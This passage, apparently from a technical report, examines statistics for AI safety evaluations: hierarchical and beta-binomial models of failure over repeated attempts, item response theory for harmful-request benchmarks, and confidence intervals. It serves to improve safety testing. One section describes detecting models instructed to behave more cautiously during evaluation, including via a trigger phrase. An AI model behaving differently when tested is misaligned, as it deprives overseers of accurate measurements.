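Here α_m is the advantage or disadvantage of model m, δ_i is a question effect that all the models share, and γ_im is noise. This version uses scores directly, not logits. With two models, subtracting one score from the other on the same question removes δ_i, and testing whether α differs between them is mathematically identical to Miller's paired test. Adding a random effect for each cluster also recovers Miller's clustered standard error, assuming that any two questions in a cluster are equally correlated and that this correlation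 is the same in every cluster. If some templates produce near-copies and others produce varied items, the two methods can disagree, and Miller's formula is then preferable because it takes the correlation directly from the data.

The choice of random effects can matter more than the choice between the two methods. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. The models' accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. A first analysis with an effect for each subject but none for each question gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models. Adding an effect for each question lowered it to 1.30, close to the paired test's 1.28, because the first analysis had treated the difficulty shared by all six models as noise.

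Six models make 15 pairs, so some will look different by chance. Five pairs differed significantly when Mandujano Reyes tested each separately, and three still did after a correction for the number of tests. With the same correction, the mixed model found two significant differences, and the third narrowly missed the threshold. The mixed model can also fail without an obvious warning. In an early simulation, Mandujano Reyes built weak clustering into right-or-wrong answers, but the software estimated the variance between clusters as zero. An evaluator relying on that estimate would have wrongly concluded that the items were independent.

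For a comparison of two models on a balanced test, then, the random-effects approach gives mostly the same results as simpler formulas. It is more useful when there are many models, clusters of unequal size or different numbers of trials per item.

### Why not use the best-fitting difficulty for each item?

An evaluator could avoid assuming a distribution by estimating each item's failure probability separately. The estimate that best fits the data is the item's observed failure frequency. In 1948, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed that this kind of approach can give wrong estimates even with unlimited data.

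In Neyman and Scott's best-known example, someone measures many objects twice each with the same instrument and wants to estimate the variance of the instrument's errors. Maximum likelihood estimates each object's size as the average of its two measurements. That average usually fits the two measurements better than the true size does, so the errors look too small. As the number of objects grows, the estimated error variance approaches half the true value. The bias never averages out because each new object adds another unknown size along with its two measurements. Neyman and Scott called these unknown sizes *incidental parameters*.

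Item failure probabilities are incidental parameters too. The observed frequencies in the invented suite have a variance of 0.0397, while the estimated variance of the true probabilities is 0.0339. The excess is trial noise, which would remain even if 5,000 items were tested four times each. With one trial per item, every best-fitting probability would be 0% or 100%, so the items would appear to differ as much as possible.

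A more sophisticated version of the mistake is to calculate the observed frequencies first and then fit a Beta distribution to them as if they were exact. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that this method can be badly calibrated when there are few trials. In the invented data, it would raise the intraclass correlation from 0.60 to 0.70. A Beta distribution fitted this way also cannot directly accommodate frequencies of exactly zero, which are common.

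Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, examined an earlier method that handled frequencies of zero by sorting the frequencies into bins. They simulated 10,000 problems with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 100 attempts at each. The binned method put far too much weight near zero. The beta-binomial likelihood, which integrates out each problem's probability, fitted the even spread much better.

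In 1999, James Berger, Brunero Liseo and Robert Wolpert made a general case for removing a nuisance parameter by averaging over it, which gives an *integrated likelihood*, rather than by setting it to its best-fitting value, which gives a *profile likelihood*. Their main reason was that a profile likelihood can fail to reflect how uncertain the nuisance parameter is. For example, an item with no failures in four trials has a best-fitting failure probability of zero, but a probability of 10% would also give that result about two thirds of the time.

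Averaging over an item's possible difficulties requires weights, and the usual objection is that somebody has to choose them. With a hierarchical model, the evaluator can estimate the weights from the other items, but must still assume the shape of the distribution. An evaluator who only wants the average failure rate can use each item's best-fitting value, which is its observed failure frequency, because each frequency is correct on average. However, using these values biases estimates of the spread of difficulty and anything that depends on it.

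### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has built software for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to three typical evaluation problems, using two data sets. The evaluator specifies a statistical model with a prior for each unknown quantity, and the software draws thousands of samples from the posterior distribution. The institute's *HiBayES* web page presents the approach as a way to work with smaller data sets, because running an AI agent on a single task can cost hundreds of dollars.

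In the first application, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding, with a 95% interval from 44% to 49%, and at 84% on reasoning, with an interval from 83% to 85%. Conventional 95% intervals calculated from the same figures are practically identical, running from 44% to 50% and from 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues say the hierarchical intervals are much wider than the conventional error bars and conclude that the conventional approach encourages overconfidence, but those error bars show one standard error, which corresponds to an interval of about 68%.

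The two approaches differ on overall accuracy. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because there were more than five times as many reasoning questions as coding questions. The hierarchical model puts overall accuracy midway between the two domains, and an evaluator could get much the same figure by averaging the two domain scores. Giving coding and reasoning equal weight is a decision about the population, like the choice to make one in five of the invented requests a reworded one, and a statistical model cannot show that it is right.

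The second application compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four tests, each with between 257 and 3,498 questions. Conventional t-tests and the hierarchical model both showed GPT-4o doing better on the same two, so modelling changed little with this much data. Luettgau and colleagues use "shrinkage" here for the width of the hierarchical intervals, but the term normally refers to estimates moving towards a common mean.

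The third application models the difficulty of individual questions, which the first two do not do because they use only one response per question. Four language models attempted GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents at three levels of difficulty, with ten attempts per task. Two of the models, o1 and o3-mini, ran at several levels of reasoning effort, which is roughly how much computation a model uses before it answers. The data set contains 11,650 attempts. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed, as in the invented suite.

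Luettgau and colleagues combined the two models described above. A logistic equation gives an expected success rate based on the language model, the difficulty level, the reasoning effort and the task. The actual success probability varies around that rate according to a Beta distribution. They compared this model with one that lacked the Beta step, and the Beta version scored clearly better on an estimate of how well each would predict new data. They recommend beta-binomial models for agent evaluations in general.

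That recommendation seems sensible for data with so many zeros and ones, but the comparison shows a little less than the paper implies. Luettgau and colleagues describe the simpler version as leaving out differences between tasks, although its equations include a term for each task. Each task's term is the same for all four language models, and the prior keeps the terms for different tasks fairly similar. Some of the Beta version's advantage may therefore come from the tight prior on the simpler one.

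In the analysis, more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks, but not clearly on hard ones. A developer could use this result to decide where extra computation is worth the cost. A plain average over all tasks would not show how the benefit varies with difficulty.

Luettgau and colleagues also propose that an evaluator can call two models equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is risky for safety work because a model tested on very few items has a wide interval, which may easily contain the narrow interval of a well-tested model. An evaluator following the rule could then call the two equally safe mainly because one had hardly been tested.

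### NIST's study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested logistic mixed models on a larger scale, using simulated data and the results of 22 language models on three public benchmarks. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, which tests knowledge in several languages.

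The mixed model and simple averaging produced similar estimates of generalized accuracy, the counterpart of one minus the population failure rate. On GPQA-Diamond, however, NIST found the widest intervals with one score per question, narrower ones after averaging several trials of each question, and the narrowest with the mixed model. Simple averages remained valid for this purpose, so the mixed model improved precision rather than correcting a bias.

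NIST claims this extra precision only for models that are "well specified", meaning the assumed structure fits the data. If difficulty does not follow the assumed distribution, a narrow interval may be wrong. NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions. But the three benchmarks count wrong answers, which are usually much more common than safety failures. A suite in which 45 of 50 items never failed provides much less information for such a check.

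The mixed model also estimated how hard each question was for the 22 models. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder than the others. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. Either language models struggle with different questions than people do, or the labels were inaccurate. In both cases, someone writing a safety suite would be unwise to assume that the items that look hardest will produce the most failures.

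Another use is to separate inconsistency from difficulty. A group of the tested models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on judging whether an argument is logically valid. Success varied more from question to question on the table problems, while on the logic problems the models more often got the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Two safety suites with the same failure rate could differ in the same way. A developer might be able to find and fix failures that always occur on the same few requests, but unpredictable failures spread over many requests would need a different remedy.

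### Failure over repeated attempts

A hierarchical model is most useful when the evaluator wants to know how many items would fail at least once over repeated attempts. For an item with failure probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Coding researchers use an equivalent measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem.

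Putting each item's observed frequency into this expression gives poor results, because an item with no failures in four trials gets a failure probability of zero, even over a million attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses simulations to show that this estimate is biased. In the invented suite, the estimate can never exceed 10%, since only five of the 50 items failed.

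Integrating over the fitted Beta distribution allows for items that have not failed yet. The share of items with at least one failure in N attempts is

1 − Be(a, b + N) / Be(a, b)

For the invented data, this gives about 11% for four attempts, close to the observed 10%. The estimate rises to only 21% for 100 attempts and 28% for 1,000 because so many items have failure probabilities extremely close to zero.

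Feng and colleagues built a method called SABER on this model. They estimate a by maximum likelihood from a small number of trials and then extrapolate from the share of items that failed at least once in those trials:

share after N attempts = 1 − (1 − share after K attempts) × (K/N)^a

Starting from the observed share removes the need for b and partly corrects for a true distribution that is not quite a Beta. With the invented figures of 10% after four attempts and a = 0.04, the formula also gives about 21% for 100 attempts.

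Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using 100 trials per request to predict the share that would fail at least once in 1,000 trials. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and grader, SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the shortcut. (The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, but the abstract and the detailed results both give 1.66.) SABER's largest error was about six points. In all 12 combinations, at least 72% of the requests eventually failed, so the test provides little evidence about how well SABER would work for a model that resists most requests. The test also extrapolated to only ten times as many trials as Feng and colleagues had measured.

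Kazdan and colleagues use the same likelihood and add a method for allocating a limited number of trials. Over many attempts, the result depends almost entirely on items with very low failure probabilities, because the others will already have failed. They therefore direct new trials to the items that look least likely to fail. The beta-binomial likelihood still works when items have different numbers of trials. In simulations, this allocation helped most when a few items were much more resistant than the rest, but its benefit was difficult to isolate in real data. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not cover a user who adjusts each request in response to earlier refusals.

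### How much the assumed shape decides

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that forecasts of this kind depend on more than the data. With K trials per item, the data can determine only the first K *moments* of the distribution of failure probabilities, which are the averages of p, p², p³ and so on up to p^K. These are enough to calculate the share of items that fail at least once in up to K attempts. For any larger number of attempts, different distributions can produce exactly the same pattern of results but give different shares. Testing more items with K trials each doesn't help to tell these distributions apart.

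In the invented suite, the Beta distribution and the logistic mixed model fitted earlier have the same mean and variance. Under both, about 11% of items fail at least once in four attempts, but the percentages differ at 100 attempts.

| Assumption about difficulty | Items failing at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Each item's observed frequency is its true failure probability | 10% |
| One Beta distribution for all items | 21% |
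| One Beta distribution for reworded requests, and plain requests never fail | 16% |
| Logistic mixed model for all items | 28% |
| No assumed shape | 10% to 93% |

The last row uses a simple bound from Singh and Singh and treats the observed 90% of items without a failure as exact. Allowing for the sampling error from having only 50 items widens the range to between 3% and 99.8%, at 95% confidence. The bound is cautious and uses only the number of items that never failed, so a more elaborate calculation could narrow the range. But much of the apparent precision of the 21% comes from the Beta distribution, not from the 200 responses.

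Suppose each of the 40 plain requests has a true failure probability of one in 1,000. The chance of seeing no failures in 160 trials, as in the invented data, would be 85%. Yet about 63% of the plain requests would fail at least once if each were tried 1,000 times. Four trials per item are too few to distinguish this situation from one in which plain requests never fail.

Singh and Singh also checked beta-binomial forecasts against published results with 10,000 attempts per problem. They calculated what an evaluator would predict from 64 attempts at each of an unlimited number of similar problems. Two of the forecasts were reasonably close. For Llama 3 8B on a set of mathematics problems, the forecast was that 8.7% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, and the full data gave about 6.6%. For the larger Llama 3 70B on programming problems, the figures were 72% and 68%. On GSM8K, a set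 of easier mathematics problems, the forecast for the 70B model was 0.001%, but the full data gave about 0.2%, some 200 times higher. The discrepancy came from a single problem that the model solved in only 13 of 10,000 attempts. The model solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, and the fitted Beta distribution gave almost no probability to such a low success rate.

A more flexible distribution can sometimes help. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues found that, in coding tests, adding a separate group of problems with a success probability of exactly zero was particularly informative when many problems had probabilities close to zero. The third row of the table applies a similar idea to the plain requests. Such a group is still an assumption, though, and could be dangerous in a safety evaluation, because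 it means treating some requests as permanently safe on the evidence of a few acceptable responses.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of small evaluations, argues that a single at-least-once figure for a whole data set should come from a hierarchical Bayesian model, and that it is unclear how to construct a conventional interval. Feng and colleagues do construct one for their forecasts, using the standard error of *a*. Their interval reflects uncertainty about *a* on the assumption that difficulty follows a Beta distribution, but it does not cover the possibility that difficulty follows a different distribution. That possibility accounts for the gap between 21% and 28% in the invented data.

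Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators report direct estimates separately from forecasts that depend on a statistical model, and test the forecasts against additional trials where possible. Their result also means that the advice to prefer new items over repeated trials holds only for estimating an average failure rate. To learn what happens after 100 attempts without assuming a distribution, an evaluator needs to run each item at least 100 times.

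## Estimating item difficulty from the answers of other models

An evaluator can also estimate how hard an item is by running it on other models. A request that made most earlier models fail will probably be hard for the next one too. *Item response theory* (IRT) is a statistical method based on this idea. Educational testers use it to compare students who answered different questions. In a safety evaluation, models take the place of students, and an acceptable response counts as a correct answer.

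The evaluator first runs the items on many models to estimate how difficult each item is, a step called *calibration*. A new model then has to answer only some of the items, because the evaluator can use the estimated difficulties to predict how it would do on the rest.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model:

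Pr(model m fails item i) = σ(b_i − θ_m), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here b_i is the difficulty of the item and θ_m is the *ability* of the language model. In a safety test, ability means a general tendency to respond acceptably, not intelligence. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty fails it half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it fails 27% of the time, and if it is one unit lower, 73%. The failure rate depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point is arbitrary, and analysts often set it at the average ability of the models they used for calibration. The equation is a logistic mixed model with an added term for each language model, but the evaluator now keeps and reuses the estimated difficulties.

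The two-parameter model adds a *discrimination*, a_i, for each item:

Pr(model m fails item i) = σ(a_i(b_i − θ_m))

Discrimination measures how sharply an item separates safer models from less safe ones. If an item has difficulty 1 and a model has ability 2, the model fails the item 38% of the time when the discrimination is 0.5, 27% when it is 1, and 12% when it is 2.

### From three items to a failure rate

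Suppose the evaluator of the invented suite had already run its 50 items on many earlier models and used the one-parameter model to estimate the difficulties below. These difficulties are also invented, and were chosen to fit the rest of the data well.

| Items | Difficulty | Failures in four trials | Expected failure probability at ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reworded | 4 | 4 | 95% |
| 1 reworded | 2 | 3 | 73% |
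| 2 reworded | 1 | 2 each | 50% |
| 1 reworded | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| 3 reworded | −2 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 reworded | −3 | 0 | 2% |
| 40 plain | −7 | 0 | 0.03% |

The evaluator sends the new model only three of the reworded requests, with difficulties 2, 1 and 0, four times each. The model fails them 3, 2 and 1 times, for a total of six failures in 12 trials. The best-fitting ability is the one at which six failures would be expected. That ability is 1, where the three failure probabilities add up to 1.5 per round, or six over four rounds. The evaluator then computes the failure probability of all 50 items at that ability and averages them. Although the model failed half of its 12 trials, its expected failure rate on the full suite is 6.3%, close to the 6% from the full run of 200 responses.

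A 95% interval for the ability runs from about −0.2 to 2.2, which corresponds to suite failure rates between 3.8% and 9.2%. The interval from the full 200 responses was only slightly narrower, from 3.9% to 8.1%. Twelve responses can do almost as well because the item difficulties were already estimated from the earlier models' answers. The calculation assumes that these difficulties hold exactly for the new model. If the new model had an unusual weakness and failed half the time on ten of the plain requests, its true suite failure rate would be about 16%, but the estimate from the three reworded requests would still be 6.3%.

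Calibration shows how hard the items in the suite are, but estimating the population failure rate also requires knowing how common such items are outside the suite.

### 192 models and eight benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the largest study of this kind. They ran up to 192 chat models on eight public benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Five of the benchmarks, including HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AdvBench, consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model fails an item by refusing it. The other two are Health-ORSC, which tests what the researchers call contextual harm, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

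Each model answered each item once, at temperature zero, and the benchmark's prescribed grader scored the response. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then removed unanswered items and items on which every model had the same result, which left 5,067. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark, integrating out the language models' abilities while estimating the item parameters. Afterwards they estimated each language model's ability, with some shrinkage towards the average.

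Even 192 models are few for this purpose, since tests for people typically have thousands of test-takers and far fewer items. If every observed model above some ability passes an item and every one below it fails, the fit keeps improving as the discrimination increases, so the estimate grows without limit. *Regularisation*, which here means adding priors that make extreme values implausible, prevents this.

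To test the remedy, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two random halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Only 28% remained on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench without the regularising priors, compared with 68% and 76% with them. So even the regularised estimates exaggerate how well the selected items separate models, for the same reason that the items with the most failures tend to have somewhat fewer on a retest.

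The case for estimating discrimination with so few models is less clear than the paper suggests. A likelihood-ratio test rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks, but a criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily favoured the simpler, equal-discrimination model on seven of them. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited another collection of HarmBench results, covering only 81 models, and found that a one-parameter model predicted left-out responses much better than a two-parameter model with a single ability.

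The single responses also contain trial noise, even at temperature zero. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same items to the same online models again, and the median model's results changed on 2.8% of items in one benchmark and on 25% in TruthfulQA. In TruthfulQA, a small change in wording can move a response across the grader's threshold.

### Choosing items during the test

A short test works best if the evaluator picks the right items. In the two-parameter model, the information that one response provides about a model's ability is

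information = a_i² × p_i × (1 − p_i)

where p_i is the model's failure probability on the item. With equal discriminations, an item that the model fails half the time provides about five times as much information as one that it fails 5% of the time. *Computerised adaptive testing* uses this formula to choose each item. The evaluator starts with a guess at the model's ability, sends the most informative item, updates the guess and repeats. A safer model therefore gets harder items. The raw failure rate on the chosen items has no meaning of its own, because the procedure looks for items on which the outcome is uncertain.

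Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on models they had left out of the calibration. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, while using 97% to 99% fewer items than the full benchmarks. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% at 25 items, and by 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

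In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive testing to six benchmarks, each with between 29 and 82 models, and measured how well a short test reproduced the ranking of ten left-out models. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full results, compared with 0.73 for six random items. However, calibrating the items first took up to a million responses, so they recommend the method for benchmarks that many models will take and advise against it for a one-off evaluation.

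On two of the other benchmarks, random selection did at least as well as adaptive selection. With 17 items from HarmBench, the correlation was 0.90 for adaptive selection and 0.92 for random. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection had not reached it after 3,000. An evaluator who can run a few hundred items may gain nothing from adaptive testing, and the average over random items estimates the suite failure rate without any model of difficulty.

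### Whether safety is one trait

A single ability can predict a model's results on the rest of a suite only if those items depend on the same tendency as the items it has already answered. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this with the 134 models that had a valid score on every item. They estimated eight abilities for each model, one per benchmark, and used factor analysis to look for a smaller number of underlying quantities that could account for the correlations between them. One factor explained 47% of the variance between model abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They consider at least two factors well established but are less certain of the third, because their statistical criteria disagreed about it.

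Models that do well on some of the benchmarks tend to do badly on others. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, but both were negatively correlated with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can improve on the first two by refusing more requests of every kind, but it will then do worse on the third. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging all eight benchmarks, 25 random items reproduced the overall ranking with a correlation of 0.82 instead of 0.65, a larger improvement than any method of choosing items produced.

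Stewart and colleagues looked for a single trait within a narrower area, the refusal of harmful requests, using results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford. Four of its datasets seemed to measure this trait, but on three of them the models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had results for 81 models on 398 usable items. It contains direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

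Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest and compared their prediction errors on the hidden responses using log-loss (lower is better). The best model with a single ability had a log-loss of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a model with a separate ability for each of the three kinds of request. The copyright items differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the tested model has memorised it. But even without the copyright items, separate abilities for direct and contextual requests predicted slightly better than a single ability (0.278 against 0.293).

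In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion, that safety is mainly one-dimensional. They sent 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages, to 61 configurations of commercial models, with ten trials of each, and collected 1.9 million responses. They drew this conclusion because the largest factor in the results was 7.37 times as strong as the next one. On a second set of prompts the ratio was 3.31, barely above their chosen cut-off of 3.

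The findings conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues tested only harmful prompts, not the harmless requests or factual questions that separated the abilities in the larger study. Their 61 configurations also came from only 16 base models at different sampling settings, and one family, Grok, failed far more often than the others. Much of the single dimension could therefore be the difference between Grok and the other models. A shared ability may be a fair approximation for a suite of similar harmful requests, but it would be a mistake to use a new model's answers to direct requests to predict how it handles copyright, honesty or unnecessary refusals.

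### Whether difficulty carries over to a new model

Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the set of AI models used to estimate them and are not intrinsic to the item. But if the Rasch model holds exactly, different sets of AI models will give the same difficulty estimates, apart from a constant shift and sampling error.

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested whether difficulty estimates depend on any single model in the reference panel. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, uses a panel of nine open models and runs every item 40 times on each, which separates trial noise from a real mismatch between model and item. They removed one model at a time, re-estimated the difficulties and compared them with the originals. The order of the items hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least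 0.978 in all four test categories.

The difficulty estimates moved more. The median shift was about 0.1 units, but the most affected 5% of cases moved by at least 0.34 to 0.52 units, depending on the category. A shift of 0.5 units would change an expected failure probability from 10% to about 15.5%. The median shifts were also 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as sampling error alone would have produced, so the estimates depended on which models were in the panel.

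A new model can also lie outside the panel's range, where few calibrated items are near its level. For this case, Wang and colleagues combine plain requests with techniques such as role-play to find new items that the model fails about half the time. They then run these items on the panel to place them on the existing scale. They tried this with five models from families not in the panel, and the model was outside the panel's range in seven of the 20 combinations of model and category.

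The worst case was Falcon-H1R-7B on harmful requests. The panel's abilities ran from −0.76 to 1.05. Falcon's estimated ability was 4.91 from a short adaptive test, 3.60 from all the calibrated items, and 3.28 after new items were added. All three estimates rank Falcon as the safest of the five new models, but they imply failure rates of 2.0%, 6.9% and 9.3% on an item of difficulty 1. Developers often aim to make new models safer than any earlier one, so abilities above the panel's range may be common in practice.

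Zhang and colleagues checked how well IRT predicts results for a family of models left out of the calibration. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of safe from unsafe results. IRT scored 0.834, while a simple table of how often the other families had failed each prompt in each language scored 0.863. When the missing results were instead scattered at random, IRT scored 0.939 and the table 0.894. However, an evaluator testing a new developer's model is in the first situation, where the table was more accurate.

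The tests of adaptive selection did not involve this difficulty, because many of the left-out models had close relatives in the calibration set. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the left-out models at random from a group that included 36 versions of Qwen and 17 OpenAI models. They acknowledge that their results do not show whether the same items will remain informative for future models.

Stewart and colleagues found a related problem when they compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated ability. The two groups still differed on 13 HarmBench items, which psychometricians call *differential item functioning*. When ability was estimated separately for direct, contextual and copyright requests, the groups still differed on only one item. The single score may have mixed several traits, or the separate ability estimates may have absorbed real differences between the developers.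 With only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, they could not tell which.

Translation can also change an item's difficulty, and the change can differ between models. Zhang and colleagues therefore included separate terms in their statistical model for each language's overall difficulty, each model's weakness in that language, and each prompt in that language. Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, although earlier research had led Zhang and colleagues to expect more failures in languages with little training data. Across all its configurations, Grok failed 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In a few cases, a faulty translation caused the change in difficulty. For example, a request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it.

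Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used about 100 models to calibrate translated versions of the same mathematics and general knowledge questions separately in up to 11 languages. On the mathematics questions, the average rank correlation between two languages was about 0.5 for difficulty and 0.1 for discrimination. Adaptive tests based on the two-parameter model favour items with high discrimination, and the information formula squares discrimination, which magnifies any error in it. An evaluator who reuses a calibration in a new setting would probably do better to rely on difficulty alone.

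One safeguard, called *person-fit*, is to check whether a new model's pattern of failures is plausible given its estimated ability. The check should flag a model that passes the hardest items and fails the easiest ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested it by instructing models to be extremely cautious during an evaluation. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary models, it caught 90% of runs in which the caution applied to one category of harm, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on. It caught only 35% when the caution applied to every item, because a model that is more cautious throughout looks just like a model with a higher ability. The check used 196 items and worked about as well with 100 in a partial test, but even 100 items is ten times the length of the shortest adaptive tests.

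### Rankings, rates and missing items

Most studies of short tests judge them by whether they rank models correctly, which is easier than estimating how often a model fails. If three models have true failure rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, a test that estimated them at 10%, 20% and 30% would still have a perfect rank correlation. Spagliardi and colleagues' results all concern ranking, so the six items from AIR-Bench do not provide a failure rate.

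Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a regression on the calibration models to estimate full benchmark scores from short test results, then applied it to the left-out models. Their 25-item truthfulness test predicted TruthfulQA scores with a typical error of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for random items. An error of five points may be acceptable when scores are far apart, but it is about as large as the whole failure rate that Anthropic reported for harmful requests to Fable 5.1 without a system prompt. The error might be smaller on a benchmark where failures are rare, but the evaluator would have to check this before using a short test to decide whether a model fails 1% or 5% of the time.

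The ability scale can also hide how large a difference is in practice. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95%, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues present this spread as an advantage of IRT. However, their example scores of 95.7% and 99.9% mean 43 failures and one failure per 1,000 items, so the failure rates already show the difference, in units that someone deciding on a release can interpret.

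Calibration also removes items, which changes the average. An item that every model passed, or every model failed, cannot distinguish between models, and its difficulty has no finite best estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped only 188 items, or 3.6%, so the effect on their scores is limited. Wang and colleagues kept an item only if at least one panel model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which reduced the harmful requests category from 500 items to 293.

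In the invented suite, if no earlier model had failed a plain request, the evaluator would drop all 40 of them. The new model's raw failure rate would rise from 6% to 30% without any change in its behaviour. Putting the dropped items back with a failure probability of zero would restore the 6%, but this assumes that a new model never fails an item that every earlier model passed. To avoid that assumption, the evaluator could run a random sample of the dropped items on each new model and estimate its failure rate on them separately.

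### Difficulty measured in human time

Some evaluators of AI capabilities measure difficulty without using other models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimates how long a skilled person would need for each task. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, with the logarithm of the human time in place of the estimated difficulty b_i. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Adding or removing a language model does not change the human times, and they can be used for a new model even if it does not resemble the old ones.

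The result still depends on the statistical model. METR published a note on this, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, in March 2026, and a correction that month lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The method also assumes that two tasks that take people equally long are equally hard for a model, apart from random variation. NIST found that question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulty for language models. This is a reason to doubt the assumption, although a label is a cruder measure than a timed attempt.

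Most safety items have no obvious equivalent of human completion time. A person can decline a harmful request in a second, whether it is plain or cleverly reworded, so that time wouldn't help predict which version is more likely to get past a model's refusals. The time a skilled attacker needs to make a model fail would be more relevant, but it depends on the model.

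## Whether reported intervals contain the true rate as often as claimed

When evaluators publish an interval with a failure rate, they usually base it on the normal approximation, which rests on the central limit theorem (CLT). Suppose n independent items, run once each, produce k failures. The observed rate is p̂ = k/n, and the 95% interval is

p̂ ± z√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n], where z = 1.96

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept this formula for tests with thousands of items but argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it makes small tests look far too precise. The formula is least reliable for small tests with low failure rates, which are common in safety evaluations.

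If a model has a true failure rate of 1% and is tested on 100 independent items, the chance that it fails none of them is 0.99^100, or 37%. In that case p̂ and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The evaluator would be claiming 95% confidence that the model never fails. The interval contains the true 1% only when the model fails between one and five items, so its coverage is about 63%.

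The lower limit can also fall below zero. Bowyer and colleagues show that this happens whenever p̂ is less than 1/(1 + n/z²), which is 3.7% for 100 items. An evaluator can replace a negative limit with zero, but cannot as easily fix an interval that has shrunk to a point.

Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a minimum number of items because it depends on the situation. When failures are rare, the expected number of failures is a better guide than the number of items. A test of 1,000 items on a model that fails 0.1% of the time has one expected failure, as in the example above, and the same 37% chance of recording none.

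### Three other intervals

The normal interval goes wrong because it computes the standard error from the observed rate, which may be zero by luck. Edwin Wilson's method, from 1927, asks which true rates p would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, computing the standard error from p each time. The answer is every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ z√[p(1 − p)/n]. Solving for p gives the *Wilson interval*:

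[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

After zero failures in 100 items, it runs from 0% to 3.7%.

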